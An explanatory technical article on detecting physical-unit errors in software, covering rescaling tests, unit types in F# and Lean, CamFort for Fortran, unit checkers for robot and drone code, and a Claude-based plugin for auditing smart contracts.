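The check is also less useful if a model writes both the formula and the list of variables, because the model will probably leave the same quantity out of both. Formula-search programs such as AI Feynman, which use the null space to reduce the number of variables, also depend on having a complete list.

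### Rescaling a program

The theorem assumes that a law holds in all units. For a program, one can test that assumption directly by changing the units and running the program again:

1. Pick a random positive factor for each base dimension.
2. Multiply each input by these factors, raised to the exponents in its dimension vector.
3. Run the program and check that each output has changed by the factor that its own vector requires.

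The tester needs to know the dimensions of the inputs and outputs but doesn't have to read the code. When a model writes the program, the person who requested it, not the model, should supply those dimensions.

Suppose a model writes a function that takes a pendulum's length L and returns 2π√(L/9.81). For L = 1 it returns 2.006. If a change of units multiplies lengths by 3 and times by 2, the input becomes 3 and the output should double to 4.012. The function returns 3.475 and fails, because 9.81 is an acceleration in metres per second squared and it stayed the same when the units changed. If the function takes g as a second input, the tester multiplies it by 3/2², which gives 7.3575. The function then returns 4.012 and passes.

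The factors should be random because convenient ones can hide the fault. With 4 for length and 2 for time, the factor for an acceleration is 4/2² = 1, so the function with the fixed 9.81 returns the expected 4.012.

Whether the fixed 9.81 is an error depends on how people use the function. Like the engineer's T = 2√L, the function is correct in metres and seconds, but if someone enters a one-metre length in feet, as 3.28, it returns 3.63 seconds. Scripts written by models are likely to contain many constants without units, so a tester who wants few false alarms has to ask for those constants as inputs.

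Unlike reading a formula term by term, the test works on loops, tables and compiled code, and it accepts ln p₂ − ln p₁ because the result is the same in all units. But it only checks dimensions, so a function that adds metres to feet or returns 6πμvd for the drag still passes. It also covers only the branches that run. The computer scientist Andrew Kennedy proved that a program in a language with unit types always passes, but most programs have no such types.

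Software engineers call this kind of test metamorphic. It compares a program's outputs for related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) proposes such tests for ocean models because exploratory scientific software often has no known results to compare with.

### Packages that randomise units

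The Python package numericalunits, by Steve Byrnes, builds a dimensional check into ordinary calculations. It assigns random values to the metre, kilogram, second, coulomb and kelvin, and defines all other units from them. A programmer multiplies each input by its unit and divides each result by the unit wanted. If the dimensions are consistent, the random values cancel and two runs of the whole calculation give the same results. If the results differ, the calculation probably contains a mistake.

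Suppose the pendulum function runs twice, first with the metre set to 3 and the second set to 2, then with the metre set to 0.5 and the second set to 4. If 9.81 has no units, the period of a one-metre pendulum comes out as 1.74 seconds in the first run and 0.35 seconds in the next. If the programmer writes 9.81 metres per second squared, both runs give 2.01 seconds. Each quantity is stored as an ordinary number, so the method also works with old compiled routines whose source nobody can read. It can handle both metres and feet, as long as the programmer attaches the right unit to each input. The *numericalunits* page on piwheels lists releases from 2012 to May 2026.

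Byrnes acknowledges that the package shows that there is a mistake but not where. It can also miss an inconsistent term whose effect is too small to appear in the digits people check. False alarms can occur too, for example when a numerical routine stops at a fixed error tolerance such as 0.000001 regardless of the units. He advises giving the tolerance units, and adds that users would want to know if a result depends so heavily on it. The package doesn't treat radians or moles as independent units, and it can convert temperature differences between Celsius and kelvin but not temperature readings.

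Rounding can make even a correct program give slightly different digits after rescaling. Hardtke proves a version of the theorem that allows for this. If a function misses the required scaling by at most a small fraction ε under every change of units, it differs from a formula in dimensionless groups by at most the same fraction. It therefore makes sense to test with a tolerance, although a few random runs can't establish the bound for every change of units.

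The ocean model MOM6 avoids rounding differences. As MOM6's *Dimensional Consistency Testing* explains, the program multiplies its internal quantities by powers of 2 that depend on their units, and reverses the scaling before output. Computers store a number as a fraction times a power of 2, so such a factor changes only the stored exponent. Consistent code gives answers that are identical to the last bit, even with factors as large as 2¹⁴⁰. If the answers differ, programmers look for the first difference between detailed logs from two runs, which helps them find the faulty expression. A separate tool suggests powers chosen so that different combinations of units don't share a factor, as they did with 4 and 2 in the pendulum example.

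MOM6 also scales horizontal and vertical lengths separately, so adding a depth to a horizontal distance fails the check even though both are in metres. *Self-consistency Testing in the MOM6 Ocean Model in Support of Open Development* (Hallberg, Adcroft and Ward, 2020) gives the example of gravitational acceleration, g. In one step of the model, the change in a current's speed is g times the time step times the slope of the sea surface. The slope is a height divided by a horizontal distance, so g must have the dimensions of horizontal length squared divided by the product of height and time squared. Writing g as a bare 9.8 in that line of code would change the answers under most choices of scaling factors.

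The developers left some external packages out of the test, including the one that calculates seawater density. Temperature offsets are also a problem for the test, because adding a constant to convert Celsius to kelvin changes the rounding, so the answers no longer match to the last bit.

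## Unit types in programming languages and proof assistants

Rescaling tests find an inconsistency by running the program. A compiler can find it before the program runs if units are part of the program's types. A type is the label that a compiler keeps for each value, such as "whole number" or "text", so that it can reject operations that make no sense. Since 2008, programmers in Microsoft's language F# have been able to attach a unit to the type of a number:

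```fsharp
[<Measure>] type m
[<Measure>] type s

let distance = 100.0<m>
let time = 8.0<s>
let speed = distance / time
let total = speed + distance
```

The first two lines declare metres and seconds. The compiler works out that `speed` is in m/s and then rejects the last line, because m/s and m don't match. It catches this error even if no test runs that line. Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, the article that introduced the feature, gives a similar example in which the compiler rejects code that adds a height to an acceleration.

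### How a compiler infers units

The article's author, Andrew Kennedy, had worked out the method in the 1990s for his doctoral thesis. It relies on the fact that units form an *abelian group* under multiplication. The order and grouping of the factors don't matter, multiplying by the unit 1 changes nothing, and every unit has an inverse that cancels it. The *Units of Measure* chapter of the F# language specification uses these laws to define when two units are the same, so kg m/s² and m kg/s² are interchangeable.

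Adding dimension vectors follows the same laws, but F# has one exponent for each declared unit rather than each dimension. It therefore checks units, and the compiler treats metres and feet as unrelated, just as it does metres and seconds.

Programmers don't have to label everything. Where a unit is missing, the compiler inserts an unknown and solves for it. Take a function that squares one argument and divides by another:

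```fsharp
let f (x: float<_>) (y: float<_>) = x * x / y
```

The underscores leave the units open, and the compiler proceeds as follows:

1. It gives x the unknown unit u and y the unknown unit v.
2. Multiplication multiplies units, so x * x has the unit u².
3. Division divides them, so the result has the unit u²/v.
4. Nothing in the function restricts u or v, so the compiler leaves both open and records that f takes a u and a v and returns a u²/v.

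The function is now generic in its units. If x is a speed and y an acceleration, the result is in (m²/s²)/(m/s²), which is metres. If the body were x * x / y + x, the addition would require u²/v = u, which simplifies to u = v, so the function would accept only two arguments with the same unit.

If the equations have a solution, the method finds the most general one, and all the others are special cases of it. *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (Haynes, 2026) uses the same inference in a new language called Clef.

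Early versions of F# allowed only whole-number exponents on units, which caused some false alarms. In 2011 a reader of Microsoft's article tried to compute the noise voltage of a resistor, which engineers state in volts per square root of a hertz. The compiler rejected the square root because the result would have contained a fractional power of the second. F# has accepted fractional exponents since version 4.0, released in 2015.

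The compiler erases the units after checking them. The compiled program works with ordinary numbers, so it runs no slower than one without units, but it can't look up a value's unit while it runs.

### What the scaling theorem guarantees

In Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, the main result is that a well-typed program behaves the same whatever units its user chooses. For the function f above, this means that for any positive factors a and b,

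$$f(ax, by) = \frac{a^2}{b}\, f(x, y).$$

This is a strong restriction. For positive x and y, setting a = 1/x and b = 1/y gives

$$f(x, y) = k\,\frac{x^2}{y}, \qquad k = f(1, 1).$$

The units of f therefore determine the whole function except for the constant k, which the theorem does not determine. A car that brakes from speed v with deceleration a stops after a distance of v²/(2a), so k should be ½. At 12.5 m/s and 5 m/s², that distance is 15.6 metres. A function with k = 1 has the same type but returns 31.25 metres.

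Some unit libraries lack this guarantee. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) presents a function written with Squants, a Scala library, that adds 2 in whatever unit its argument has. Given 1 inch, it returns 3 inches (7.62 cm), but given the same length as 2.54 cm, it returns 4.54 cm. In F#, the bare 2 has no unit, so the compiler would accept the function only for pure numbers.

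The theorem also doesn't apply to a program that names a unit in one of its constants. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) illustrates this with Newton's method for square roots, which repeatedly improves a guess. To find the side of a square with an area of 4 m², a program might start from a guess of 1 in the current unit of length. One step gives 2.5 metres if that unit is the metre and 200.005 metres if it is the centimetre. Both versions are well typed. A tester who rescales such a program has to treat the constant as another input, like the 9.81 in the pendulum function.

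Without such constants, some programs can't do anything useful. For example, a function that takes only a mass and returns a time must always return zero. Changing the unit of time doesn't change the input but must rescale the output, and zero is the only number that stays the same when rescaled.

### Converting between units

Kennedy's theorem requires a language that can't convert units by itself. A function that turns metres into feet multiplies by about 3.28, and that number is no longer right if the size of the metre changes and the foot stays the same. F# leaves conversion to the programmer. Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* gives the example

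```fsharp
let convertg2kg (x : float<g>) = x / 1000.0<g/kg>
```

If a programmer converting grams to kilograms multiplies by the factor 1000 g/kg instead of dividing by it, the result is in g²/kg, and the compiler rejects it wherever the program needs kilograms. But the compiler checks only the units, so if the programmer types 100 instead of 1000, it accepts an answer that is ten times too large.

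Allen's calculus, a language small enough to prove theorems about, has both unit conversion and a scaling theorem. Adding metres to feet is an error, but a programmer can write `x in ft`, and the language takes the conversion factor from the unit declarations. Allen proves that Kennedy's guarantee holds in full for programs without conversions or unit constants. For programs with conversions, it holds for any change that scales all units of the same dimension by the same factor. This condition can't be weakened, because any other change alters the result of some conversion.

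For many simple programs, the calculus can also show how an error in the declarations would affect the answer. If a program converts metres to feet and back, a wrong conversion factor does no harm because it cancels. If a program computes a squared speed from feet and reports it in metric units, declaring the foot 1 per cent too long makes the answer about 2 per cent too large, because the answer depends on the square of the foot's declared length. Sometimes the analysis cannot determine the effect, for example on a sum in which only one term was converted.

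Other systems convert units automatically. In 1978, Karr and Loveman proposed a compiler that inserts the conversion factor. The Haskell library *units 2.0*, on Hackage, gives each value a dimension as its type and stores all values in one set of units, so it converts only when a program creates a value from a number or reads it back as one.

| System | 3 metres plus 10 feet | Source of the factor |
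|---|---|---|
| F# | error | a number the programmer types |
| Allen's calculus | error, unless the programmer requests a conversion | the unit declarations |
| Karr and Loveman's proposal | 6.048 metres | the unit declarations |
| Haskell's units library | 6.048 metres | the library's definitions |
| Squants | 6.048 metres | the library's definitions |

For code written by a model, taking conversion factors from a shared table seems safer than typing them again in each program. It matters less whether adding quantities in different units should be an error, because automatic conversion is correct as long as the inputs are labeled with the right units.

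### CamFort and existing Fortran code

Much scientific code is in Fortran, which has no unit types. CamFort, an open-source tool, adds them in comments:

```fortran
!= unit metre / sec :: v0
real, parameter :: v0 = 20
```

CamFort reads unit labels written in Fortran comments, infers the remaining units and reports contradictions. The compiler ignores comments, so the labels can't break a working program.

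Unit checking is difficult to apply to large programs because they need so many unit labels. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues, 2020) estimates that scientific Fortran declares about one variable for every ten lines of code, so a million-line weather model would need about 100,000 labels. In the paper's corpus of small programs, inference reduced the number of labels needed by about 80 per cent. The same reduction in the weather model would still leave about 20,000 labels to write.

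CamFort can also suggest which variables to label. It writes the program's unit equations as a matrix and finds a smallest set of variables whose units determine all the others. For a program that computes a falling object's position from

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + v_0 t + x_0,$$

it asks for the units of a, v₀ and x, and infers that t is in seconds and x₀ in metres.

In F#, adding units to one function means adding them wherever the program calls it, which makes it hard to convert an old program bit by bit. Danish and colleagues extended CamFort so that scientists can label a program gradually. The tool can also help reveal errors in a program with no labels. For example, it infers from sqrt(x) + x that x has no unit, and a reader who knows that x is a length will notice the mistake.

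The new version solves each module separately and stores a summary for the modules that use it. In a fluid simulation, this reduced the number of equations imported by the main module from about 5,000 to 471. Splitting a deliberately hard artificial program of about 700 lines into separate files cut the running time from 17 minutes to under 9 seconds.

The researchers then checked three modules of the Weather Research and Forecasting model, which has more than half a million lines of code, and wrote 71 labels in all. One equation was meant to convert grams to micrograms but multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, so its result was too small by a factor of a trillion. In an ocean module, the labels for some intermediate wind speeds contradicted each other. The third finding was a false alarm, because the code mixed temperature changes in kelvin and Celsius, which are the same size. Finding one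 certain bug and one probable bug with 71 labels is a good result, but three modules are a small sample.

### Dimensions in Lean

In Lean, a dimension check can be part of a proof. Bobbin and colleagues define a physical variable as a number paired with a dimension. Users can then prove dimensional homogeneity, for example by showing that acceleration has the dimension of velocity divided by time.

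During type checking, F# rejects an expression that adds a length to a time. In their system, Lean accepts it because the dimension is part of the value, not its type. The definition of addition fixes the dimension of the result only when both inputs have the same dimension. Nobody can therefore prove the dimension of a mismatched sum, and the mistake is found only when someone needs that fact.

The researchers' main example is the Lennard-Jones potential, a formula for the energy between two molecules:

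$$V = 4\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{12} - \left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{6}\right]$$

The Lean definition requires σ to be a length and ε to be an energy, but puts no condition on r, the distance between the molecules. The theorem about the force between the molecules does require r to be a length. If a model writes only the definition, Lean will accept a temperature for r. Whoever requests the code should therefore also request a theorem about the result's dimension, and should write the statement of that theorem themselves.

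Allen's calculus is also written in Lean, but has units in its types and rejects a mismatched sum immediately. It comes with a full proof of the pi theorem for its programs, including those that convert units. Allen's proofs use classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, and so avoid the obstacle that Botta and Jansson met in Idris.

### Where unit types fail

A type checker can check that a program's unit labels are consistent, but not that they are correct for the data. This problem arises most often with data from outside the program. Files usually contain bare numbers, and Microsoft's reference page describes the F# function `FloatWithMeasure` as creating a value with units from a plain number. The compiler accepts whatever unit the programmer chooses. If one program writes an impulse in pound-seconds and another reads it as newton-seconds, both will still compile.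 A mismatch of this kind led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. To catch such a mismatch, the file has to include its units, and the program reading it has to check them against the expected ones.

Casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as having another type, leave a similar gap inside the program. Fortran's `transfer` function returns its first argument as the type of its second, and CamFort gives the result the second argument's unit without checking whether that makes sense. A model may well add a cast to remove a compiler error, so a reviewer should search for casts first.

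Matrices are harder because their entries often have different units. Suppose a program tracks an object's position and speed, and updates both with a matrix after a time step t:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The t in the top right corner must be in seconds, since it turns a speed into a distance. The entry below the diagonal must be in 1/s, and the diagonal entries are pure numbers. An F# array has one unit for all its elements, so programmers tend to remove the units before doing linear algebra, and the compiler can't check the units from that point on.

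In Allen's calculus, each matrix entry has the unit of its output component divided by the unit of its input component, a rule due to George Hart. Two lists of units therefore determine the whole matrix, and moving t to the bottom left corner causes an error. The calculus also rejects a subtler mistake. A standard method for finding the main axes of a symmetric matrix subtracts one diagonal entry from another, which is meaningless if one is the variance of a position and the other the variance of a speed. Without units, the same code would run and return axes that depend on whether the positions were in metres or feet.

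Finally, unit declarations can be wrong, even in official documents. The F# specification declares the newton as `kg / m s^2`. Under the specification's precedence rules, this means kg/(m s²), which is a pascal, the unit of pressure. A programmer who copied the line would get an error when setting a force in newtons equal to mass times acceleration, although that equation is correct. Bobbin and colleagues define luminous efficacy, which relates visible light to power, with seconds cubed in the denominator. The seconds cubed belong in the numerator, because a watt is kg m²/s³. Lean accepts the mistake because a definition can have any dimension.

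A checker can catch a wrong declaration only if another one contradicts it. Suppose a program declares a yard as 3 feet, a foot as 0.3048 metres and a yard as 0.9 metres. The first two imply that a yard is 0.9144 metres, so Allen's checker rejects the set. If the third declaration were missing and the foot were mistyped as 0.3084 metres, the set would be consistent and every conversion between feet and metres would be wrong by about 1 per cent.

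This matters most when a model writes both the code and its declarations. Suppose a file lists altitudes in feet, but the model mistakenly labels the column as metres. If the rest of the program is consistent with that label, the compiler reports no error, even though every altitude is too large by a factor of 3.28. Haynes notes that Clef's compiler checks generated code by the same rules as any other code, but those rules don't check the declared unit against the source of the data.

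As with rescaling tests, the labels on the inputs and outputs should come from a person or the data's documentation, not from the model. If the model's code contradicts them, the compiler reports an error. Because CamFort suggests which variables to label, a person would have few labels to write. The falling-object program needs three.

### Why few programmers use unit types

Programmers have had unit-checking tools for decades but have mostly ignored them. *SA4U* (2022) found that popular open-source drone firmware uses no unit libraries, although drones depend on physical quantities throughout. Proposals to add units to Java and to the Fortran standard were rejected.

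Many unit-checking libraries exist. *The Next 700 Unit Checkers*, a 2018 survey, selected 82 libraries from about 3,700 search results. *Lack of Adoption of Units of Measurement Libraries* reports about 3,700 working libraries, which may be the same search results counted less strictly. For that paper, researchers interviewed three developers and a scientist and surveyed 91 practitioners from online forums to find out why people don't use unit libraries.

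In *Unit of measurement libraries, their popularity and suitability*, McKeever, Bennich-Bjorkman and Salah give several reasons for the limited use of unit libraries: developers don't know about them, find them cumbersome, worry about speed, or work in ways that leave units out. McKeever et al. expect use to stay limited until units are part of the language or the editor. Squants is an example of how these libraries can be cumbersome. Multiplying metres by metres gives square metres, and multiplying by metres again gives cubic metres, but doing so once more causes an error because the library doesn't define that product.

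Unit types don't slow a program down at run time if the compiler erases them, so the effort of writing labels is a more serious objection than speed. *SA4U* describes having to label every variable as the major drawback of unit libraries. Tools that guess units from variable names avoid most of that work, but their results are less certain.

Code-writing models should reduce the work of adding unit labels, because they can write thousands quickly, even with an awkward library. The adoption surveys don't measure this effect, and typing the labels is only part of the work. When Danish and colleagues labelled the weather model, they also had to find out what the units were. They started with the comments in the code and turned to textbooks and research papers where the comments were incomplete. A model can read the same sources, but it may guess when they don't give a unit, and nothing in the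 label would show that it was a guess.

Allen's own project shows that models already do the engineering part of this work well. Claude Fable 5 did much of it for the calculus's 11,100 lines of Lean, while Allen set the design and reviewed every theorem. Lean could check each proof the model wrote, but it could not have checked whether the values in a column labelled "metres" were in metres.

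## Finding unit errors in code that declares no units

Most code that handles physical quantities has no unit labels, so a checker has to infer the units from other evidence. Researchers have tried this mainly on robot software. Much of that software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which a robot's components exchange data in standard messages. The documentation gives the unit of each message field, and a checker can use those units to infer others in the code.

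### Units from shared messages

In *Phriky-Units*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) describe a tool that finds unit errors in C++ programs that declare no units. They spent three or four days building a table of units for 246 fields and similar items in the ROS libraries. The table lists `pose.position.x` in metres, for example. Because so many robots use the same libraries, one table works for all of them, and programmers don't have to label anything.

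One of the bugs they found is in a distance calculation. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of two squares, but the program squares `err_x`, the difference in x, and forgets to square `err_y`. Phriky-Units catches the mistake as follows:

1. It finds the robot's x and y positions in its table and labels them as metres.
2. The program computes `err_x` and `err_y` by subtracting positions, so the tool labels both as metres too.
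3. On line 30 the program squares `err_x`, which doubles the exponent and gives square metres.
4. The plus sign on line 30 now has square metres on one side and metres on the other, so the tool reports an addition of inconsistent units.

The compiler accepts this line because both values are ordinary numbers. Tests can also miss the mistake, because the answer is correct when `err_y` is 0 or 1. With differences of 3 and 4 metres, the faulty sum gives a distance of 3.6 metres instead of 5. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) reports a similar bug in code for a robot called Romeo. The developers fixed it as soon as the researchers asked about it.

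Many variables have no link to a message, so the tool needs rules for unknown units. If a program adds an unknown quantity to a length, the tool treats the unknown as a length too. If the program multiplies them, the result could have any unit, and the tool marks any warning that depends on it as low confidence. In 213 robot projects, Ore and colleagues judged 40 of the 46 high-confidence warnings to be correct, or 87 per cent, but only 64 of the 171 low-confidence ones. Constants caused many of the low-confidence false alarms. For example, a drone program multiplies by 10,000 when it calculates thrust, but the code doesn't give that number's unit.

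The 87 per cent is the share of warnings that were right. The researchers couldn't calculate recall because nobody knows how many unit errors the projects contain.

### Six million lines of robot code

Also in 2017, the tool's developers ran it on a much larger collection, 3,484 public repositories with 5.9 million lines of C++. It reported 357 inconsistencies in 211 of the repositories (6 per cent).

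| Type of inconsistency | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One variable receives values in different units | 267 | 75% |
| Addition or subtraction of different units | 61 | 17% |
| Comparison of different units | 29 | 8% |

One message type, for velocities, was involved in 41 per cent of the cases. Some programmers use it to hold a change in position, which they then add directly to a position. Others put the robot's heading in the field for its turning speed.

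The survey probably undercounts errors. Phriky-Units can label a variable with units only if it can trace the variable to a ROS library, and programmers often use plain numbers instead of ROS types. Among variables named "time" or "duration", only 39 per cent had one of the ROS types for time. The developers also counted only high-confidence warnings, so a single unlabelled constant in a product could keep an error out of the count. The tool checks only dimensions, so it misses any confusion between metres and centimetres.

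Other features of the survey raise the count. About 30 per cent of the code was duplicated, so the same mistake may have been counted several times. And if 87 per cent of the warnings were correct, as in the smaller study, about 46 of the 357 were false alarms.

### Units from variable names

Kate, Ore and colleagues, in *Phys* (2018), set out to label more of the variables that have no link to a message. Their tool also uses variable names, which are informative but unreliable, so it works with probabilities. It has a table of 41 common words, such as "distance" for metres, and looks for them inside each name. If n letters match, the initial probability is

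$$p = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{n}{12},$$

where 12 is the length of the longest word in the table and 0.5 means no evidence. The name `linearSpeedXMps_` contains "speed", which has five letters, so the probability that it is in metres per second starts at 0.71.

Phys then analyzes how the program uses each variable. Variables that a program adds, compares or assigns to each other probably have the same unit, and the argument of a sine is probably in radians. The tool gives these clues more weight than variable names. It connects the variables in a graph and passes probabilities along the links until they converge. To limit false alarms, it reports a mismatch only if the three most likely assignments of units all produce one.

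Phys found a bug that Phriky-Units had missed in the code for the Summit XL, a wheeled robot. To control the motor, the program takes the difference between a wheel's target speed and its measured speed. The measured speed comes from a ROS message and is a rate of rotation, in 1/s. The target has no message type, but Phys traced it through several assignments and gave it a probability of 0.81 of being in metres per second. The programmer had forgotten to divide by the wheel's radius. With a radius of 0.1 metres, the wheels must turn at 10 radians per second to move the robot at 1 m/s, but this code sets the target to 1. Kate and colleagues note that engineers often blame the motor controller for this kind of fault and make it more sensitive, which can make the robot unstable.

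In 30 test files, Phys inferred units for 783 variables that don't come from the ROS libraries, compared with 302 for Phriky-Units. In 90 files, Phys gave 246 warnings, about twice as many as Phriky-Units, and 85 per cent of Phys's warnings were correct. But the comparison of warnings is biased towards Phys, because the researchers chose 60 of the files from those in which Phys had already reported something.

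### Units from a running program

Names are less helpful in drone firmware, where a variable called `altitude` may hold metres or centimetres. The tool in *SA4U* infers units from the values themselves. It runs the firmware in a flight simulator, records the program's variables once a second and compares them with quantities whose units the simulator knows. It uses three rules:

- A variable that always stays close to a known quantity has the same unit.
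- A variable that stays close to a fixed multiple of a known quantity has a unit scaled to match. If it is always 100 times the altitude in metres, it is in centimetres.
- A variable that predicts a value the quantity later reaches, as a target altitude does, has the same unit as the quantity.

SA4U also reads the definitions of MAVLink, a protocol for messages between a drone and its pilot's computer. MAVLink gives distances in metres in more than 450 message fields and in centimetres in 35 others, so programmers can easily confuse the two. SA4U treats metres and centimetres as different units, so it checks units as well as dimensions.

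Phys accepts a subtraction that causes a known bug in ArduPilot, a popular open-source firmware, because both numbers are lengths. The bug is in a function that estimates how far a drone will be from an obstacle after a given time. The function stores the current gap in centimetres but calculates the change in metres. If the obstacle is 10 metres away and the gap closes by 6 metres, the function subtracts 6 from 1,000 and returns 9.94 metres instead of 4. The drone then fails to detect that it will pass too close.

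SA4U found 14 new bugs in ArduPilot and another firmware, PX4. Phys found none of them. SA4U also found five of the six known bugs that the researchers tried. But it needs a simulator, and it can't infer anything from a variable that doesn't change during the test flight. Its deductions can also be wrong. For example, it could label an emergency altitude in metres as centimetres, and then report correct code as an error. Of 32 warnings in five randomly chosen files, 12 were false alarms.

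### Coordinate frames

Most of the new bugs SA4U found involved a coordinate frame. To interpret a position such as (2, 0, 0) in metres, one must know where the origin is and which way the axes point. By ROS convention, the axes of a robot's body point forward, left and up, while those of a camera image point right, down and forward. A point 2 metres straight ahead is therefore (2, 0, 0) in body axes and (0, 0, 2) in image axes. Both use metres, so a program can mix the two and still pass any unit check.

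*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) treats a coordinate frame as a type, much as F# treats a unit. It infers frames from the names in ROS messages and from configuration files, then follows them through the program's rotations and shifts. The paper's example is code that connects ROS to ORB-SLAM2, which builds a map from camera images and uses right-down-forward axes. The code should convert a position from ROS axes to ORB-SLAM2's, move it from the camera's frame to the map's, and convert it back to ROS axes, but the programmer left out the last conversion. A point 2 metres forward on the map therefore comes out as (0, 0, 2), which the rest of the robot's software reads as 2 metres up.

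The researchers sent 52 of PhysFrame's warnings to the developers of active projects. They had received 18 replies, and in 15 of those cases the developers acknowledged or fixed the problem.

| Tool | Evidence it uses | Separates metres from centimetres | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-Units | ROS libraries | no | 40 of 46 (high confidence) |
| Phys | ROS libraries, names, use in formulas | no | 210 of 246 |
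| SA4U | simulated flights, protocol files | yes | 20 of 32 |
| PhysFrame | ROS messages, configuration files | checks frames only | 154 of 190 |

The figures come from different code, and each team judged its own tool's warnings, so they don't rank the tools.

### Deliberate mismatches

Most of these studies count a warning as correct if the units really disagree, but the program may still work as its author intended. *Is it a Bug?* (Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, 2024) examined 180 mismatches that Phys had reported in robot code. Two of the researchers read the surrounding code and sorted the real mismatches into three groups.

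*Unintentional* mismatches are what most people would call bugs. In one program, the programmer calculated a turning speed, `vth`, but a typo sent the robot the angle `dth` instead. This could make a heavy robot turn sharply without warning. Programmers also cause unintentional mismatches by choosing the wrong message type for their data.

*Unforced* mismatches are deliberate but avoidable. One programmer used a single constant, `max_velocity`, as the limit for both speed in metres per second and turning rate in radians per second. The program works, but anyone who later raises the constant to make the robot drive faster will also make it spin faster. Other programmers store an angle in a position field that a robot on a flat floor doesn't need.

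*Paradigmatic* mismatches come from a standard method. The main example is a robot with differential drive, which steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. For the left wheel, a typical program contains

```cpp
left_vel = msg.linear.x - msg.angular.z;
```

which subtracts a turning rate in radians per second from a speed in metres per second. Canelas and colleagues regard this mismatch as unavoidable, and note that introductory robotics courses teach the practice. They found that ordinary programming errors, such as typos and badly copied code, were only a minority of the mismatches.

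"Unavoidable" seems too strong. The speed of the left wheel is v − ωb/2, where v is the robot's speed, ω its turning rate and b the distance between its wheels, and this formula is dimensionally consistent. The program leaves out b/2, which makes it a hidden constant, as in the engineer's T = 2√L for a pendulum. If the wheels are 0.4 metres apart and the robot should move at 0.5 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second, the left wheel should run at 0.3 m/s. The line above gives −0.5 m/s, which would run the wheel backwards. The code can still work if a later step rescales the turning rate, or if a person with a joystick steers less.

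Simple feedback controllers have the same problem. A program may calculate a turning rate by multiplying an angle error by a gain. The units are consistent only if the gain is in 1/s, which programmers rarely write down.

Developers disagree about such warnings. Ore and colleagues showed eight flagged pieces of code to ten researchers from robotics labs and asked whether each was problematic. Of the 80 answers, 45 were yes, 27 maybe and 8 no. One person, who gave four of the eight no answers, said that many of these hacks work and that an average programmer might be unable to fix them.

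Canelas and colleagues recommend that tools ignore the standard patterns, show unforced mismatches as mild warnings and reserve errors for unintentional mismatches. This would make developers more likely to trust the tools. But a tool that ignored the pattern in all differential-drive code would miss cases where the programmer had forgotten the wheel spacing. It could instead prompt the programmer once for the unit of the missing constant, then stop warning about it.

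Some false alarms come from the analysis itself. Phys ignores which branch of a program runs, so it reports an error if a variable holds a speed in one branch and a turning rate in the other, even though the two are never used together. It also analyzes one file at a time, so if a project consistently stores an angle in a position field, Phys can't distinguish that convention from a mistake.

AI models learn from public repositories, so the code they write probably shows these habits too. A warning about such code is therefore good evidence that a constant or a message has an undocumented meaning, but weaker evidence that the program will fail.

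### Language models as annotators

A language model can infer units from variable names, comments and documentation together, without a table of words or message fields. In March 2026 the security company Trail of Bits released a plugin that uses Anthropic's model Claude to do this. The plugin is mainly for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and exchange digital tokens. Solidity, a common language for writing them, has no unit types.

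In financial code, each kind of token is a dimension of its own. Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* works through a trading pool that holds an amount x of token A and an amount y of token B. The price of B in terms of A has the dimension [A]/[B]. The pool's liquidity is √(xy). If a programmer calculates the price as x divided by the liquidity, the dimension is

$$\frac{[A]}{\sqrt{[A][B]}} = \sqrt{\frac{[A]}{[B]}},$$

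which is the square root of a price. In a pool with 400 of A and 100 of B, one B costs 4 A, but the faulty formula gives 400/200 = 2. A test with equal amounts of both tokens would not expose the error, because both formulas would give 1.

The scale of a number matters too, because Solidity programs use whole numbers and may store 1.5 tokens as 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The plugin's labels record both the unit and the scale, so `D18{tok}` means a number of tokens with 18 decimal places. In an audit of a project called CAP Labs, Trail of Bits found a function that expected an amount but received the number of decimal places. For a token with 18 decimals, the program therefore calculated the value of 18 of the smallest possible units. If each unit is worth 1.05, the total is 18.9, which whole-number arithmetic rounds down to 18, so the price leaves out the 5 per cent gain.

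Deliberate mismatches occur here too. Some pools add amounts of different tokens because the tokens are designed to keep nearly equal values. The formula leaves out an exchange rate of 1, so it fails if one token loses its value.

Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* describes four phases:

1. **Discovery.** A model reads the code and writes a list of its base units, such as the different tokens, and of common combinations.
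2. **Annotation.** Several copies of the model use the list to add labels, as comments, to variables, function arguments and complicated formulas.
3. **Propagation.** The model extends the labels across function calls and into other files. It tries to repair labels that were too general and flags the disagreements that remain.
4. **Validation.** The model looks for mismatches in assignments, arithmetic and function calls, and ranks them by severity.

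The company tested the plugin on dimensional errors from several of its unpublished audits, with ten runs for each codebase. The plugin's recall was 93 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 50 per cent for a plain prompt, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Because the audits are unpublished, Claude is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

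The result is promising but hard to interpret. Trail of Bits tested its own product, and the announcement gives neither the number of bugs nor the version of Claude. If there were just a handful of bugs, the difference between 93 and 50 per cent could depend on one or two of them. The announcement also omits the false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret recall because a tool that flagged every line would have a recall of 100 per cent.

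A model makes the final decision on mismatches, although Trail of Bits says the plugin flags them "mechanically". According to the plugin's workflow instructions, a model agent called the validator detects bugs and confirms or refutes the mismatches from the propagation phase. The report's totals exclude refuted mismatches. The agents receive written rules for combining dimensions, but no type checker enforces them. The validator may remove false alarms that a strict checker would keep, such as those from the pools of equal-valued tokens, but it can also dismiss a real bug.

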